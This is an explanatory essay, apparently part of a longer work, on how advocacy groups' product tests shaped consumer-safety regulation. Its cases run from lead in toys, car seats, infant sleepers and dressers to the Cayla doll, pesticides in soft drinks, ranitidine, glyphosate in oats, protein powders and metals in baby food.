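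The campaigners had only limited influence on the details of the Act. The PIRGs wanted a lead limit of 40 ppm and the repeal of section 6(b). Congress set the limit at 100 ppm, reached in stages, and kept section 6(b), though it cut the notice period from 30 days to 15 and created a public database of complaints. The PIRGs' tests had helped to document lead in jewellery, and their staff had proposals ready when Congress wanted them, but the recalls were probably the main reason the bill passed so easily.

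Bereaved parents shaped another part of the law. Linda Ginzel's 16-month-old son, Danny Keysar, died at his childminder's home in 1998 in a Playskool portable crib that had been under recall since 1993. He was the fifth child to die in that model, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Congress Weighs Sweeping Overhaul of Consumer Product Commission*, and a sixth died later. Nobody had told the childminder about the recall, a failure that no product test could have revealed. The section of the law named after Danny requires makers of cribs and similar products to include registration cards so that they can contact owners. It also required the commission to write mandatory standards for nursery products, and in 2011 the new crib standard ended the sale of cribs with sides that slide down.

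It is hard to tell whether the Act made children safer. U.S. PIRG Education Fund earlier cited a fall in recalls of children's products after 2008 as evidence that it had. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its 40th survey, rightly warns that recall numbers don't necessarily show whether toys are safer, because they also depend on enforcement and on companies' cooperation. The survey itself relied heavily on government records, including 498 notices of toy violations in the first half of the year, although its researchers also tested toys containing AI chatbots.

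### Car seats at twice the intended speed

Advocacy testers can also frighten parents by mistake. In early January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of 12 infant car seats and recommended only two. Federal law required a frontal test at 30 mph and no side test. Consumer Reports had raised the frontal speed to 35 mph and added a side impact at 38 mph, to match the speeds used in the government's crash ratings for cars. In the side tests, some seats came off their bases, and one dummy flew across the laboratory.

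NHTSA examined the data and found that the side tests had simulated a crash at more than 70 mph. When it tested the seats at the intended speed, they stayed on their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article on 18 January, two weeks after publishing it.

The mistake came from confusing two speeds. In the government's side test, a moving barrier hits a stationary car at about 38 mph, but the car doesn't reach that speed. If barrier and car weigh the same and move off together, momentum is shared between them:

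m × 38 = 2m × v, so v = 19 mph

A laboratory that tests a child seat on a sled should therefore change the sled's speed by about 19 mph. The outside laboratory hired by Consumer Reports used about 38 mph, which is twice the change in speed and four times the energy. Pushing a stationary car to 38 mph would take a barrier travelling at about 76 mph, which fits NHTSA's finding.

The dramatic failures were therefore caused by the test itself. Repeating the tests on the same sled would not have exposed the error, because every run would have been too fast. Finding it required another laboratory and the raw data, and NHTSA settled the matter within two weeks. Consumer Reports deserves credit for withdrawing the ratings quickly, but it should have been suspicious when so many seats that met the federal standard failed so badly.

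The error let researchers measure how much ratings affect buyers, which is usually difficult because a good product may earn both a good rating and strong sales. The flawed ratings had little to do with how well the seats worked at the intended speed, so a change in demand probably came from the ratings themselves. In *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), Uri Simonsohn compared 5,471 online auctions of car seats that ended before the article was published, between its publication and retraction, and after the retraction.

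Knowledge at Wharton reports that buyers bid more for the top-rated seats and less for the poorly rated ones, but stopped soon after the retraction. Simonsohn had expected the false information to keep affecting bids, since people in psychology experiments often can't ignore what they have learned. The ratings were not quite random, because a seat that holds at 70 mph may really be stronger than one that doesn't. Even so, this is much better evidence that a published test affects a market than the fall in Samurai sales is.

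The reassuring part of the result may not apply to every error. The retraction was fast, complete and covered in the national news, and people shopping for a car seat had good reason to check. A quiet correction months later might reach far fewer shoppers.

### Inclined sleepers

Fisher-Price, a Mattel brand, introduced the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in 2009. It held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees, although paediatricians advise a firm, flat surface for sleep. An ASTM standard published in 2015 allowed sleepers to tilt that far. On 5 April 2019 the commission and Fisher-Price warned of ten deaths since 2015 among babies who had rolled over without their straps fastened. Three days later Consumer Reports reported at least 32 deaths. On 12 April Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

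Consumer Reports had learned of the deaths from accident data, not from its own laboratory tests. The commission had sent it the data and mistakenly left in the makers' names, which section 6(b) required it to remove. The section's exception for illegal products did not apply, because no mandatory standard banned this one. The recall came within a week of the larger number of deaths becoming public, which is strong evidence that secrecy had delayed a warning.

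A laboratory would have struggled to discover the danger of the Rock 'n Play sleeper by trying it out. By January 2023 the commission knew of about 100 reported deaths in the sleepers, or roughly one for every 47,000 sold. Even if the sleeper caused all of them, a tester would have had to follow about 140,000 babies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death.

Tests helped explain the deaths. The commission hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, whose team measured how babies moved and used their muscles on sloping surfaces. The team found that the slope made it easier for babies to roll over, and that once face down they had to work harder and could tire and suffocate. It concluded in 2019 that none of the inclined sleepers it examined was safe for sleep. These findings countered the argument that parents were to blame for leaving the straps undone, and supported limiting the angle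 itself.

In 2021 the commission adopted a rule that limited the angle of infant sleep products to 10 degrees. The Safe Sleep for Babies Act, signed in May 2022, banned steeper sleepers starting that November. At least eight of the reported deaths in the Rock 'n Play happened after the 2019 recall, so some families were still using it.

### Dressers that tip over

A dresser can tip over when a child opens the drawers and climbs them, because the child's weight pulls down in front of the dresser's feet. The commission has counted about 200 children killed this way since 2000. In 2016 IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers after several deaths.

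The voluntary standard at the time required a dresser to stay upright with 50 pounds hanging from an open drawer, and exempted dressers 30 inches tall or shorter. In 2018 Consumer Reports tested 24 dressers and increased the weight to 60 pounds, about what a heavy five-year-old weighs. Some tipped over, but those that stayed upright were just as useful to the campaign because they undercut any claim that a harder standard was impractical, as Volvo's four-star crash-test rating had done for cars.

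The test still didn't fully reproduce real conditions. A hanging weight stays still, but a climbing child pulls and bounces, and can tip furniture that would hold the same weight at rest. Thick carpet and drawers full of clothes also affect the result.

Parents whose children had died founded Parents Against Tip-Overs in 2018. They met members of Congress, pressed the commission and eventually reached agreement with the furniture makers' trade association. Their bill, the STURDY Act, became law in December 2022. It called for tests that represent children weighing up to 60 pounds and that account for movement, carpet and loaded drawers. The commission made a revised ASTM standard mandatory from September 2023.

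Consumer Reports had used the same 60-pound figure, but it comes from ordinary data on children's weight, so the match doesn't prove that the magazine supplied it. Its tests are better evidence that makers could meet a stricter rule. The death records showed how serious the problem was, and the parents did most to keep it before Congress for four years. Without them, the industry might have kept its voluntary standard, which was in place when many of the deaths occurred.

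### The doll with an open connection

My Friend Cayla was an internet-connected doll that used a microphone and a phone app to listen to children's questions and answer them. Campaigners had no deaths or injuries from the doll to cite. In December 2016 the publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council published tests of Cayla, Mattel's Hello Barbie and a robot called i-Que.

The Council found that anyone nearby with a phone could connect to Cayla by Bluetooth without entering a password or pressing a button on the doll. A stranger outside the house could listen through the doll or talk to the child. A physical control was clearly possible, since Hello Barbie recorded only while a child held down her belt buckle, as Murray and colleagues describe. The Council also objected to Cayla's terms, which let companies use children's recordings for other purposes, and to the doll's scripted remarks promoting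 Disney films.

The distributor said that examples of hacking were isolated and the work of specialists. The demonstration did not support this, because connecting took only an ordinary phone. The weakness was not new either. Pen Test Partners, a British security company, had made Cayla swear in early 2015, and nearly two years later strangers could still connect to the doll.

The Council needed to test only a few dolls because every Cayla with the same design and software had the same open connection, whereas lead paint can vary from one batch to the next. The Council could show that a stranger could speak to a child through the doll, but not that this had ever happened. Whether that was enough to justify a ban depended on how much risk a regulator would accept in a toy.

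German law already prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects that could secretly record people. A law student, Stefan Hessel, sent the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, a legal opinion arguing that this prohibition covered Cayla. On 17 February 2017 the agency banned the doll and told parents to destroy it. The Norwegian tests had publicised the flaw and provided evidence of it, and Hessel's opinion connected it to a law that Germany could enforce at once.

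EU-wide security and privacy requirements for wireless devices, including toys, took effect in August 2025, more than eight years after the German ban. The European Commission had adopted them in October 2021, citing studies of toys that could be used to spy on children's conversations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027, will also require makers to fix security flaws after a product goes on sale.

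## Disputed tests of drinks, cereals, medicines and supplements, 2003 to 2026

Contaminants in food and medicine are harder to check than the Cayla doll, where anyone with a phone could test whether a stranger could connect. The amounts are often a few parts per billion (ppb), which only a laboratory can measure. Critics can dispute the measurement or the threshold the tester compared it with. Tests of soft drinks in India, a heartburn drug, oat cereals and protein powders all drew one or both objections.

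### Pesticides in Indian soft drinks

The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) is a campaign group in New Delhi with its own laboratory. After it reported pesticides in bottled water, people wrote to ask about soft drinks. In 2003, mostly in May, CSE bought three bottles of each of 12 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo brands in Delhi markets and tested the 36 bottles for 32 pesticides.

India had no pesticide limit for soft drinks, so *Analysis of Pesticide Residues in Soft Drinks* (Mathur, Johnson and Kumar, 2003) used the European limits for drinking water. These allow 0.0001 milligrams per litre (mg/L) of almost any single pesticide and 0.0005 mg/L of all pesticides together. The drinks averaged 0.0168 mg/L, or 34 times the combined limit. Sprite had the lowest level, at 11 times the limit, and Mirinda Lemon the highest, at 70 times. A Coca-Cola and a Pepsi from a shop in California had none.

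The European limits had a reasonable basis, since soft drinks are nearly 90% water and India's health ministry had recently adopted the same limits for bottled water. But Europe sets the same limit for nearly every pesticide, however poisonous it is, so 34 times the limit does not mean 34 times a dangerous dose.

Coca-Cola called the report "incorrect and baseless", according to Mantell, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net. The government sent fresh bottles of the same 12 brands to two of its own laboratories, and Parliament appointed a committee to decide whether CSE was right. The Joint Parliamentary Committee's *Pesticide Residues in and Safety Standards for Soft Drinks* (2004) gives the results from CSE and from the government laboratory in Mysore:

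| Pesticide | CSE, average (mg/L) | Mysore, highest (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Lindane | 0.0021 | 0.00014 |
| DDT and its breakdown products | 0.0015 | 0.00124 |
| Chlorpyrifos | 0.0042 | 0.00078 |
| Malathion | 0.0087 | None found |

The disagreement over malathion mattered because the pesticide made up about half of CSE's total. Without it, the drinks would have averaged 16 times the combined limit. CSE suggested that the government chemists had destroyed the malathion by adding too much alkali when they neutralised the acidic drinks. The Mysore laboratory replied that it had added known amounts of malathion to some drinks and recovered more than 70%. It pointed out that malathion also breaks down in acid, so a bottle might contain some when new and none three months later.

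Two other laboratories did find malathion. The government's pollution board detected it in all six brands it tested, and a laboratory in Bangalore measured 0.0099 mg/L in a Coca-Cola, slightly more than CSE's average. The malathion CSE reported was probably real, but the laboratories tested different bottles from different batches, so nobody checked CSE's measurements directly.

CSE had identified each pesticide by the time it took to pass through a long, thin tube, and checked the result with a second kind of tube. The Mysore laboratory also used mass spectrometry, which breaks up a molecule and identifies it from the fragments. This technique is a better safeguard against mistaking a flavouring or preservative for a pesticide. CSE said the American method it followed did not require mass spectrometry at such low concentrations.

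In February 2004 the Joint Parliamentary Committee found that CSE was correct about the presence of pesticides, "strictly in respect of the 36 samples", and praised it for alerting the country, but did not endorse the amounts it reported. The committee criticised CSE for not using mass spectrometry, for comparing the drinks with European limits that India did not yet apply to them, and for lacking official accreditation. The last criticism was rather unfair, since no laboratory in India was accredited to test soft drinks. The committee also noted that 34 of the 36 bottles came from two bottling plants. CSE later answered this concern with a larger test of 57 samples from 25 plants in 12 states, which the health minister described to the Lok Sabha in 2006.

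Limits for soft drinks took much longer. Down To Earth, a magazine with links to CSE, reported in *Tightening up* that a draft rule used the European figures. However, the parliamentary committee had asked the ministry to wait for its report. By August 2004, according to the magazine's *Giant leap forward* (2004), the national standards bureau wanted to limit pesticides in the finished drink, while the health ministry's rule covered only the water used to make it. Sugar and other ingredients can also bring pesticides into the drink people swallow.

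In June 2009 India limited each pesticide in the finished drink to 0.001 parts per million (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, 2009), or about 0.001 mg/L, which is ten times the European limit for water. CSE's 2003 averages would have exceeded this limit for all four pesticides. The Mysore bottles would have met it, except that at least one contained slightly too much DDT. CSE helped bring about the limit, but whether the companies had to reduce the pesticides in their drinks to meet it depends on which laboratory's measurements were correct.

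### A heartburn drug and a heated test

Valisure, an American company that ran an online pharmacy and tested every batch of medicine it sold, petitioned regulators as a campaign group might. In September 2019, Valisure (2019) asked the FDA to recall ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac. The company had tested nine products and a sample of pure ranitidine for NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. It reported 2.4 million to 3.3 million nanograms (ng) per tablet, compared with the FDA's daily limit of 96 ng.

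Valisure used a method that the FDA had recommended for other drugs, which involved heating each sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes. Ranitidine contains both of the chemical groups that combine to form NDMA, so the heating could make the contaminant. The results suggested that it did, because Valisure found similar amounts in every brand and in the pure powder, while contamination in a factory would probably vary from maker to maker. The highest result was 3.3 million ng (3.3 milligrams), equal to about 2% of the drug in a 150-milligram tablet.

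Valisure, too, suspected the heat and said so in its petition. It ran another test at 37 °C, body temperature, and detected no NDMA from a tablet alone or in simulated stomach fluid. It then added sodium nitrite, a salt found in some processed meats. The lowest dose made no difference, but two and a half times as much nitrite produced 23,600 ng of NDMA and five times as much produced 304,500 ng. These results supported a much narrower warning than the millions of nanograms reported at the top of the petition. They also did not show that the drug was safe, because the cooler test could not detect less than 100 ng, which was already above the daily limit.

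Within days the FDA had written a method that did not heat the sample, and in October it warned laboratories against using the old one on ranitidine, as Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Warns Against Certain Methods for Testing Zantac for Carcinogen*. The FDA's tests found NDMA in every sample, but far less than Valisure had reported. According to *FDA explains levels of impurity*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, products from Sandoz, Aurobindo and Dr Reddy's exceeded the daily limit, while those from Strides Shasun and Watson did not. Valisure had reported 2.95 million ng in a Strides tablet, almost all of which the test itself must have produced.

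The FDA at first played down the danger, and in November 2019 compared the levels with those in grilled or smoked meat. Then a second private laboratory, Emery Pharma, filed a petition. In *N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in Ranitidine*, the company recalls that it suspected the heated test had produced the high numbers and looked for methods that avoided heating. After receiving information from outside laboratories, the FDA ran further tests and found that NDMA increased significantly when ranitidine was stored at higher temperatures. On 1 April 2020 the agency asked makers to withdraw every ranitidine product (Brennan, 2020, *FDA seeks withdrawal of heartburn drugs due to new carcinogen concerns*).

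Valisure takes credit for the withdrawal of ranitidine, and deserves some. It was right that the molecule was unstable, and its petition prompted the FDA to investigate. But Valisure's *NDMA carcinogen in ranitidine* still describes all ranitidine as potentially unsafe "regardless of manufacturer or storage conditions", even though storage was the FDA's main reason for acting. The agency left ranitidine approved as an ingredient and invited companies to develop a version that would remain stable in storage.

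The evidence is weaker for the theory that the body turns ranitidine into NDMA. Valisure's petition relied partly on a Stanford University study that found extra NDMA in volunteers' urine. Later FDA-led research, described in RAPS's *FDA studies*, took care to measure only NDMA formed inside the body and found no sign that ranitidine added to it. An editorial on that research suggested that an earlier urine study, since retracted, had probably counted NDMA that formed after the volunteers gave their samples, which would make its result another test artefact.

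Courts disagreed about whether the science was good enough to put before a jury. In December 2022 a federal judge in Florida rejected the evidence of experts who linked ranitidine to cancer, which ended thousands of claims. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that plaintiffs' experts could testify, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in 2025. The Florida ruling is consistent with the FDA's decision to withdraw the drug. The plaintiffs needed reliable evidence that ranitidine causes cancer in people, while the agency needed only to show that tablets could exceed a cautious limit, and heartburn patients had other medicines.

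### How to build a threshold for weedkiller

Nobody seriously disputed the measurements in the oat cereal tests by the Environmental Working Group (EWG), an American campaign group. EWG bought 61 samples of oat products and sent them to a commercial laboratory under code numbers. *Breakfast With a Dose of Roundup?*, which EWG published in August 2018, reported the weedkiller glyphosate in 43 of 45 samples made with conventionally grown oats. Of these, 31 had at least 160 parts per billion (ppb), the level above which EWG considered a serving unsafe for children. Five of the 16 organic samples contained glyphosate, but none had more than 30 ppb.

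EWG started from a level that California had proposed for adults, 1.1 milligrams a day. At that dose, the state calculated, glyphosate would cause one extra case of cancer in every 100,000 people over a lifetime. EWG wanted a risk of one in a million, so it divided by ten. It divided by ten again because children may be more sensitive:

1.1 mg ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.011 mg, rounded to 0.01 mg a day

It then assumed that a child would eat 60 grams of cereal, about two cups of Cheerios:

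0.01 mg ÷ 60 g = 0.00017 mg per gram, or about 170 ppb, which EWG lowered to 160

Each step has a precedent. California uses the one-in-a-million risk for many contaminants in drinking water, and a federal law on pesticides in food supports the extra allowance for children. But the threshold depends heavily on the steps EWG chose. Without the allowance for children, it would be about 1,800 ppb, and every sample in the August test would have passed, including the highest, a sample of Quaker Old Fashioned Oats with 1,300 ppb.

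A 60-gram serving of those oats contains 0.078 milligrams of glyphosate, which is nearly eight times EWG's daily level but 7% of California's. According to EWG, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a safety level more than 60 times higher than California's. That is at least 66 milligrams a day for an adult, and the serving contains about 0.1% of it. For a toddler, who might weigh a sixth as much, the EPA's level would still be at least 11 milligrams a day.

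The gap is so wide partly because the agencies disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *‘Probable’ carcinogenic herbicide found in breakfast foods* notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer calls it a probable cause, while the EPA and the FDA consider it an unlikely one. Someone who trusts the International Agency's judgement and wants to be very cautious with a child could reasonably use EWG's figure, but it is the wrong figure for deciding whether a company has broken the law. EWG's statement that a single serving can exceed the limit is also misleading, because the underlying risk comes from eating that much every day for a lifetime.

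Quaker and General Mills replied that any traces of glyphosate were well below the legal limits, according to Meyer's *A New Study Found Weedkiller in 28 Cereals and Other Kids’ Foods* (2018) and CBS News' *Oat cereals, snack bars test positive for trace amounts of weed killer*. EWG's *Roundup for Breakfast, Part 2* (2018) then reported the weedkiller in all 28 samples of the two companies' products, with up to 2,837 ppb in Quaker Oatmeal Squares. That sample would have exceeded EWG's threshold even without the allowance for children. In a third round of tests, 17 of 21 products were still above the threshold, so the publicity had not yet persuaded the companies to remove the weedkiller.

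### Lead in protein powders

For its test of protein supplements, Consumer Reports chose the strictest existing threshold for lead, California's maximum daily dose of 0.5 micrograms (millionths of a gram). *Heavy Metals in Protein Supplements* (2025) covers 23 powders and ready-to-drink shakes, with two or three samples of each. An accredited laboratory measured the lead without knowing the brands. In 16 of the products, one serving exceeded the threshold.

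California requires warnings about chemicals that can harm reproduction or the developing fetus. For these it takes a dose with no observed effect and divides it by 1,000. In the case of lead, officials started with the federal limit for workplace air, 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and assumed that a worker breathes 10 cubic metres in a day:

50 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 micrograms a day

The FDA started from lead in the blood. Health officials pay particular attention to children with at least 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, which is more than about 97% of young American children have. Each microgram of lead that a woman eats daily raises her blood level by about 0.04 micrograms per decilitre. The FDA worked out how much lead it would take to reach 3.5 and divided by ten for safety:

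3.5 ÷ 0.04 ÷ 10 = 8.8 micrograms a day

This is its reference level for women of childbearing age, whose lead can reach a fetus. Children absorb more of the lead they eat, so theirs is 2.2. Suppose that a serving of protein powder contains 5 micrograms:

| Daily level | Micrograms | The 5-microgram serving | Products above the level, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.5 | 10 times the level | 16 |
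| FDA, children | 2.2 | 2.3 times the level | 4 |
| FDA, women of childbearing age | 8.8 | 57% of the level | 0 |

The same serving can therefore contain ten times one official level of lead and still be well under another, and neither level marks the point where harm begins. California's level is useful for choosing between products, because lead has no benefit to the body and a shopper may as well buy the powder with less. The FDA's level is better for judging whether a woman's whole diet contains too much, because it covers everything she eats in a day. A shake with 5 micrograms of lead leaves 3.8 micrograms for the rest of the day, and two shakes would put her over.

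Consumer Reports cautioned in its published method that its results did not show whether a product broke California law. The law considers how often people typically consume a product, whereas the magazine assumed one serving every day. That assumption could be too low, since some labels recommend more than one. Serving size also affects how products compare. Naked Nutrition's Vegan Mass Gainer had the most lead per serving, 7.7 micrograms, but a serving is 315 grams. Huel's Black Edition had almost three times as much lead per gram.

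Readers who saw only that most of the products had failed missed much of this care. OPB's *A study found lead in popular protein powders* (2025), from an American public broadcaster, told its audience not to panic. It quoted the Consumer Reports journalist Paris Martineau, who said that even the highest levels were "far below the concentration needed to cause immediate harm" and that the concern was lead building up over time. Consumer Reports also started a petition for FDA action, according to WDEF's *Some protein powders, shakes contain high levels of lead and other metals*. The agency does not test supplements before they go on sale. Vega, one of the makers, told Consumer Reports that it had changed where it bought its peas, though the magazine did not attribute the change to its test. Similar arguments over lead in baby food have gone on longer and had more effect on regulation.

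### Does alarm pay?

Companies often reply to a bad result by saying that the tester profits from frightening people, and there is some truth in this. EWG's first report on oats ended with an appeal for donations. The group gets some of its money from organic food companies, including Organic Valley and Stonyfield, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Environmental Working Group or the EPA* (2018). Its results made organic oats look much better than their rivals. In *Hard Truths about Soft Drinks*, the Centre for Science and Environment told Indians that their children were drinking "a toxic potion". Valisure, a pharmacy that promoted itself as testing the medicines it sold, asked the FDA to require independent testing, which would have helped its business. A law firm had supplied some of the documents for its petition, and lawyers can earn a great deal when a drug turns out to be dangerous.

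The makers had at least as much to gain from reassuring the public. As the Indian committee's report came out, three Bollywood stars appeared in a new soft-drink advertisement. Himal Southasian's *Notorious fizz* described the advertisement as perfectly timed to distract from the report. A company can also test its own products and keep the results private, whereas a campaign group has to publish something to get attention.

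Money seems to have affected the wording and the choice of threshold more than the laboratory work. Government laboratories confirmed the presence of pesticides in the soft drinks and NDMA in the ranitidine, and the cereal companies argued that their oats were safe but did not deny that they contained glyphosate. The exaggeration came mostly from headline figures such as "34 times the limit" or "3,000,000 ng per tablet". Critics could show the flaws in those figures because the testers had published their methods. Valisure included the low-temperature results that undermined its headline figure, and it stopped selling ranitidine without expecting a refund for its stock.

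Consumer Reports, whose members pay for buying advice, also publishes favorable results. In January 2026 it tested five more chocolate protein powders that its readers had asked about. All five had so little lead that people could safely use them daily or almost daily, even by the magazine's strict threshold, according to News4Jax's *Consumer Reports tested 5 chocolate protein powders. Here’s what it found* (2026).

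## Metals in baby food, 2012 to 2026

Babies eat two to three times as much food for their weight as adults, so contamination that hardly matters for an adult can be significant for a baby. Consumer Reports began publishing tests of arsenic in children's staples in late 2011. The FDA did not finalise a limit for arsenic in infant cereal until 2020, or for lead in most baby foods until 2025. In the meantime, another advocacy group tested 168 baby foods, and a congressional subcommittee obtained manufacturers' own test results.

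### Arsenic in juice and rice

The dispute over juice began in September 2011, when the talk-show host Mehmet Oz said on television that 10 of about three dozen apple juice samples had more than 10 ppb of arsenic, the federal limit for drinking water. Oz reported only total arsenic, which combines the inorganic form, a cause of bladder, lung and skin cancer, with the organic form, which is bound to carbon. The FDA answered that most arsenic in juice is organic and "essentially harmless".

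Consumer Reports' *Arsenic in your juice* (2012) covered 88 samples of 28 apple juices and three grape juices, bought in three states and usually drawn from three production lots per juice. Nine samples had more than 10 ppb of total arsenic, and most of the arsenic was inorganic. About a quarter of the samples had at least 5 ppb of lead, the limit for bottled water. The magazine asked for limits of 3 ppb for arsenic and 5 ppb for lead, and noted that 41% of its samples already met both.

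The FDA collected 94 apple juice samples that autumn. Four of them, or about 4%, had more than 10 ppb of total arsenic, compared with about 6% of Consumer Reports' apple juice samples. All four were below 10 ppb when the FDA counted only inorganic arsenic. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the measurements than about what level was acceptable. The agency said it was confident in the safety of apple juice. It also admitted that it had not fully disclosed eight of its own earlier results, according to Food Safety News' *Consumer Reports Finds Arsenic in Apple and Grape Juice* (2011).

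Rice was a bigger problem, because it grows in flooded fields and takes up arsenic more readily than most crops. Consumer Reports' *Arsenic in your food* (2012) covered 223 samples of more than 60 rice products. Total arsenic in one Gerber infant cereal ranged from 98 to 329 ppb, so testing a single box would have been a poor guide to the product. The Gerber cereal had the highest total arsenic of the four infant cereals tested, but a serving of Earth's Best had about twice as much inorganic arsenic.

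The magazine also commissioned an analysis of a national health survey. Among 3,633 people, those who had eaten one rice food the day before had 44% more arsenic in their urine than those who had eaten none, and those who had eaten two or more had 70% more. This is good evidence that rice adds to people's exposure, but it doesn't show that anyone became ill. The rice industry's trade association said there was no documented harm from arsenic in American rice. Allan Smith, an epidemiologist who had studied arsenic in South American drinking water, replied that studies at the lower doses found in rice would take years, and that officials should not wait for them. The association was right about the direct evidence, but arsenic's effects at higher doses were well enough known to justify reducing the amount in rice where practical.

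### What happened while the limits were drafts

Two days after the rice results came out, members of Congress announced a bill to make the FDA limit arsenic in rice (Consumer Reports' *Members of Congress introduce RICE Act to limit arsenic in rice* (2012)). The bill did not become law. The FDA instead proposed non-binding action levels for inorganic arsenic of 10 ppb in apple juice, in July 2013, and 100 ppb in infant rice cereal, in April 2016. It finalised the cereal level in August 2020 and the juice level in June 2023.

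FDA's *Supporting Document for Action Level for Inorganic Arsenic in Rice Cereals* (2020) lists the Consumer Reports article among its references. But the agency based the level on its own samples, which it began collecting in 2011, before the article appeared. The magazine probably added pressure to work already under way.

The same document has the best evidence that arsenic levels fell:

| Infant rice cereals sampled | Number | Average inorganic arsenic (ppb) | At or below 100 ppb |
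|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 81 | 116.7 | 36% |
| 2014 | 76 | 103.1 | 47% |
| 2018 | 149 | 85.0 | 76% |

The average fell by 27%. The FDA cautioned that chance might explain the improvement in the last column. If the samples were random, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the average fell by about six times the standard error of the change (the typical size of a chance difference). A change in which brands the agency sampled is a more plausible explanation.

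More than half of the fall came between 2014 and 2018, after the publicity and around the time of the draft level but before the final one. Makers apparently began buying cleaner rice before the level was final. Without a comparison with a similar food that escaped attention, it isn't possible to say how much of the fall was due to the FDA and how much to the campaigners.

Arsenic in juice seems to have fallen too. The FDA (2023) reported that a growing share of apple juice samples had less than 3 ppb. According to Consumer Reports' statement on the final level, it tested 45 juices of several kinds in 2018, and all but one had less than 10 ppb of inorganic arsenic, while 58% had less than 3 ppb. Consumer Reports therefore expected the FDA's 10 ppb limit to do little for public health, as it told CBS News, and kept asking for a limit of 3 ppb.

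### What "contained" means

Healthy Babies Bright Futures (HBBF) is an alliance of non-profit groups that campaigns against toxic chemicals in young children's surroundings. In October 2019 it published *What's in my baby's food?* (Houlihan and Brody, 2019). Volunteers bought 168 containers of baby food from 61 brands in 14 metropolitan areas, and an accredited laboratory tested them for four metals. It found lead in 94% of the foods, cadmium in 75%, arsenic in 73% and mercury in 32%. Only nine containers had none of the four.

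A food "contained" a metal if the laboratory could detect it. The laboratory could detect as little as about 0.14 ppb of mercury in some foods, one-fourteenth of the limit for drinking water. A more sensitive instrument would have raised the 95% figure without any change in the food. The figure therefore measures how widespread the metals are, but not how many foods are dangerous.

Houlihan and Brody wrote that most of the metals were at low levels and "by themselves in any given food raise little concern". They were worried about the total from everything a baby eats. A consulting firm estimated for them that American children lose more than 11 million IQ points in their first two years to arsenic and lead in food, or roughly 1.5 points per child. The firm did not measure this loss directly but calculated it from surveys of diets and contamination and from studies linking the metals to IQ.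 The estimate covered all food, including milk and home cooking, so it does not show the harm from baby food alone. But the study's cover said that 95% of baby foods contained chemicals "that lower babies' IQ", which made it easy for parents to attribute the whole loss to baby food.

The estimate was more useful for setting priorities. Rice-based foods accounted for about a fifth of the loss. Four of the seven infant rice cereals in the study exceeded 100 ppb of inorganic arsenic, compared with only 24% of the FDA's 2018 samples. If the FDA's rate applied, four or more of seven cereals would exceed that level by chance about 6% of the time, so the two findings are just about compatible.

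### Inside the makers' records

Less than three weeks after the HBBF study, the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy asked seven baby food companies for their test results. Healthy Babies Bright Futures (2021) says that its study prompted the inquiry. The timing is consistent with that, and the subcommittee's *Baby Foods Are Tainted with Dangerous Levels of Arsenic, Lead, Cadmium* (2021) used HBBF's data on Walmart, Campbell and Sprout, the three companies that did not cooperate. Campbell sent only a spreadsheet stating that every product "meets criteria", without giving the criteria. It marked every food as meeting the criterion for mercury, although it had no such criterion.

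The four companies that supplied data gave the subcommittee three kinds of information that nobody could get by buying jars:

- **What the makers knew.** Nurture, which makes HappyBABY, had tested 113 finished products and sold all of them, including 29 above its own arsenic limit. It explained that it tested to monitor its suppliers and "not as a condition of product release".
- **What they did not test.** Only one of the companies routinely tested finished food. The others relied mainly on tests of ingredients.
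- **Whether ingredient tests worked.** Hain, which makes Earth's Best, had told the FDA in 2019 that its finished rice foods had 28% to 93% more inorganic arsenic than it had calculated from their ingredients.

Hain suspected a vitamin and mineral mix that made up about 2% of the food. The mix can't be the full explanation if the one batch whose results the subcommittee published was typical. That batch had 223 ppb of arsenic, which would add only 4 or 5 ppb to the food. Hain's rice foods averaged 98 ppb, so the gap was probably 20 ppb or more, and the mix would have needed about 1,000 ppb to cause it. Whatever the cause, the companies' method underestimated how much arsenic babies ate.

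Manufacturers could hardly dispute their own laboratories' figures, so the argument moved from whether the metals were there to why companies had sold the food. But the subcommittee exaggerated too. It reported results of up to 91 times the bottled-water limit for arsenic and 177 times the limit for lead, but both figures came from Beech-Nut's ingredients. The highest results for finished foods were 18 and 128 times the limits. People also drink far more water than babies eat puffs, so the comparison with bottled water exaggerated the danger. In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), the subcommittee's chairman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said some foods contained as much as 345 ppb of one metal. That figure matches a cadmium result for another Beech-Nut ingredient, not a finished food.

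The inquiry also gave companies an incentive to withhold their records, since those that handed them over got the worst headlines, while those that refused faced only suspicion. A law requiring every maker to disclose its results would remove that incentive.

### Compulsory disclosure and limits for lead

California passed such a law, AB 899, in October 2023. Since January 2024, makers selling baby food in the state have had to test samples of finished products for the four metals at least monthly. Since January 2025, they have also had to publish the results online, with enough detail for parents to look up the product they have. The law sets no limits of its own on the metals. The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did, but an outside group can now buy the same food, test it and compare the result with the published one.

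In January 2025 the FDA finalised action levels for lead of 10 ppb for most baby foods, including fruit, yogurt and mixtures, and 20 ppb for dry cereals and for root vegetables sold on their own. California's AB 899 requires a label with a code linking to the test results only where the FDA has set a level for a metal in that food, so the FDA's decision also extended the state's labelling rule.

| Food and metal | FDA draft | FDA final | Level |
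|---|---|---|---|
| Apple juice, inorganic arsenic | July 2013 | June 2023 | 10 ppb |
| Infant rice cereal, inorganic arsenic | April 2016 | August 2020 | 100 ppb |
| Most baby foods, lead | January 2023 | January 2025 | 10 or 20 ppb |

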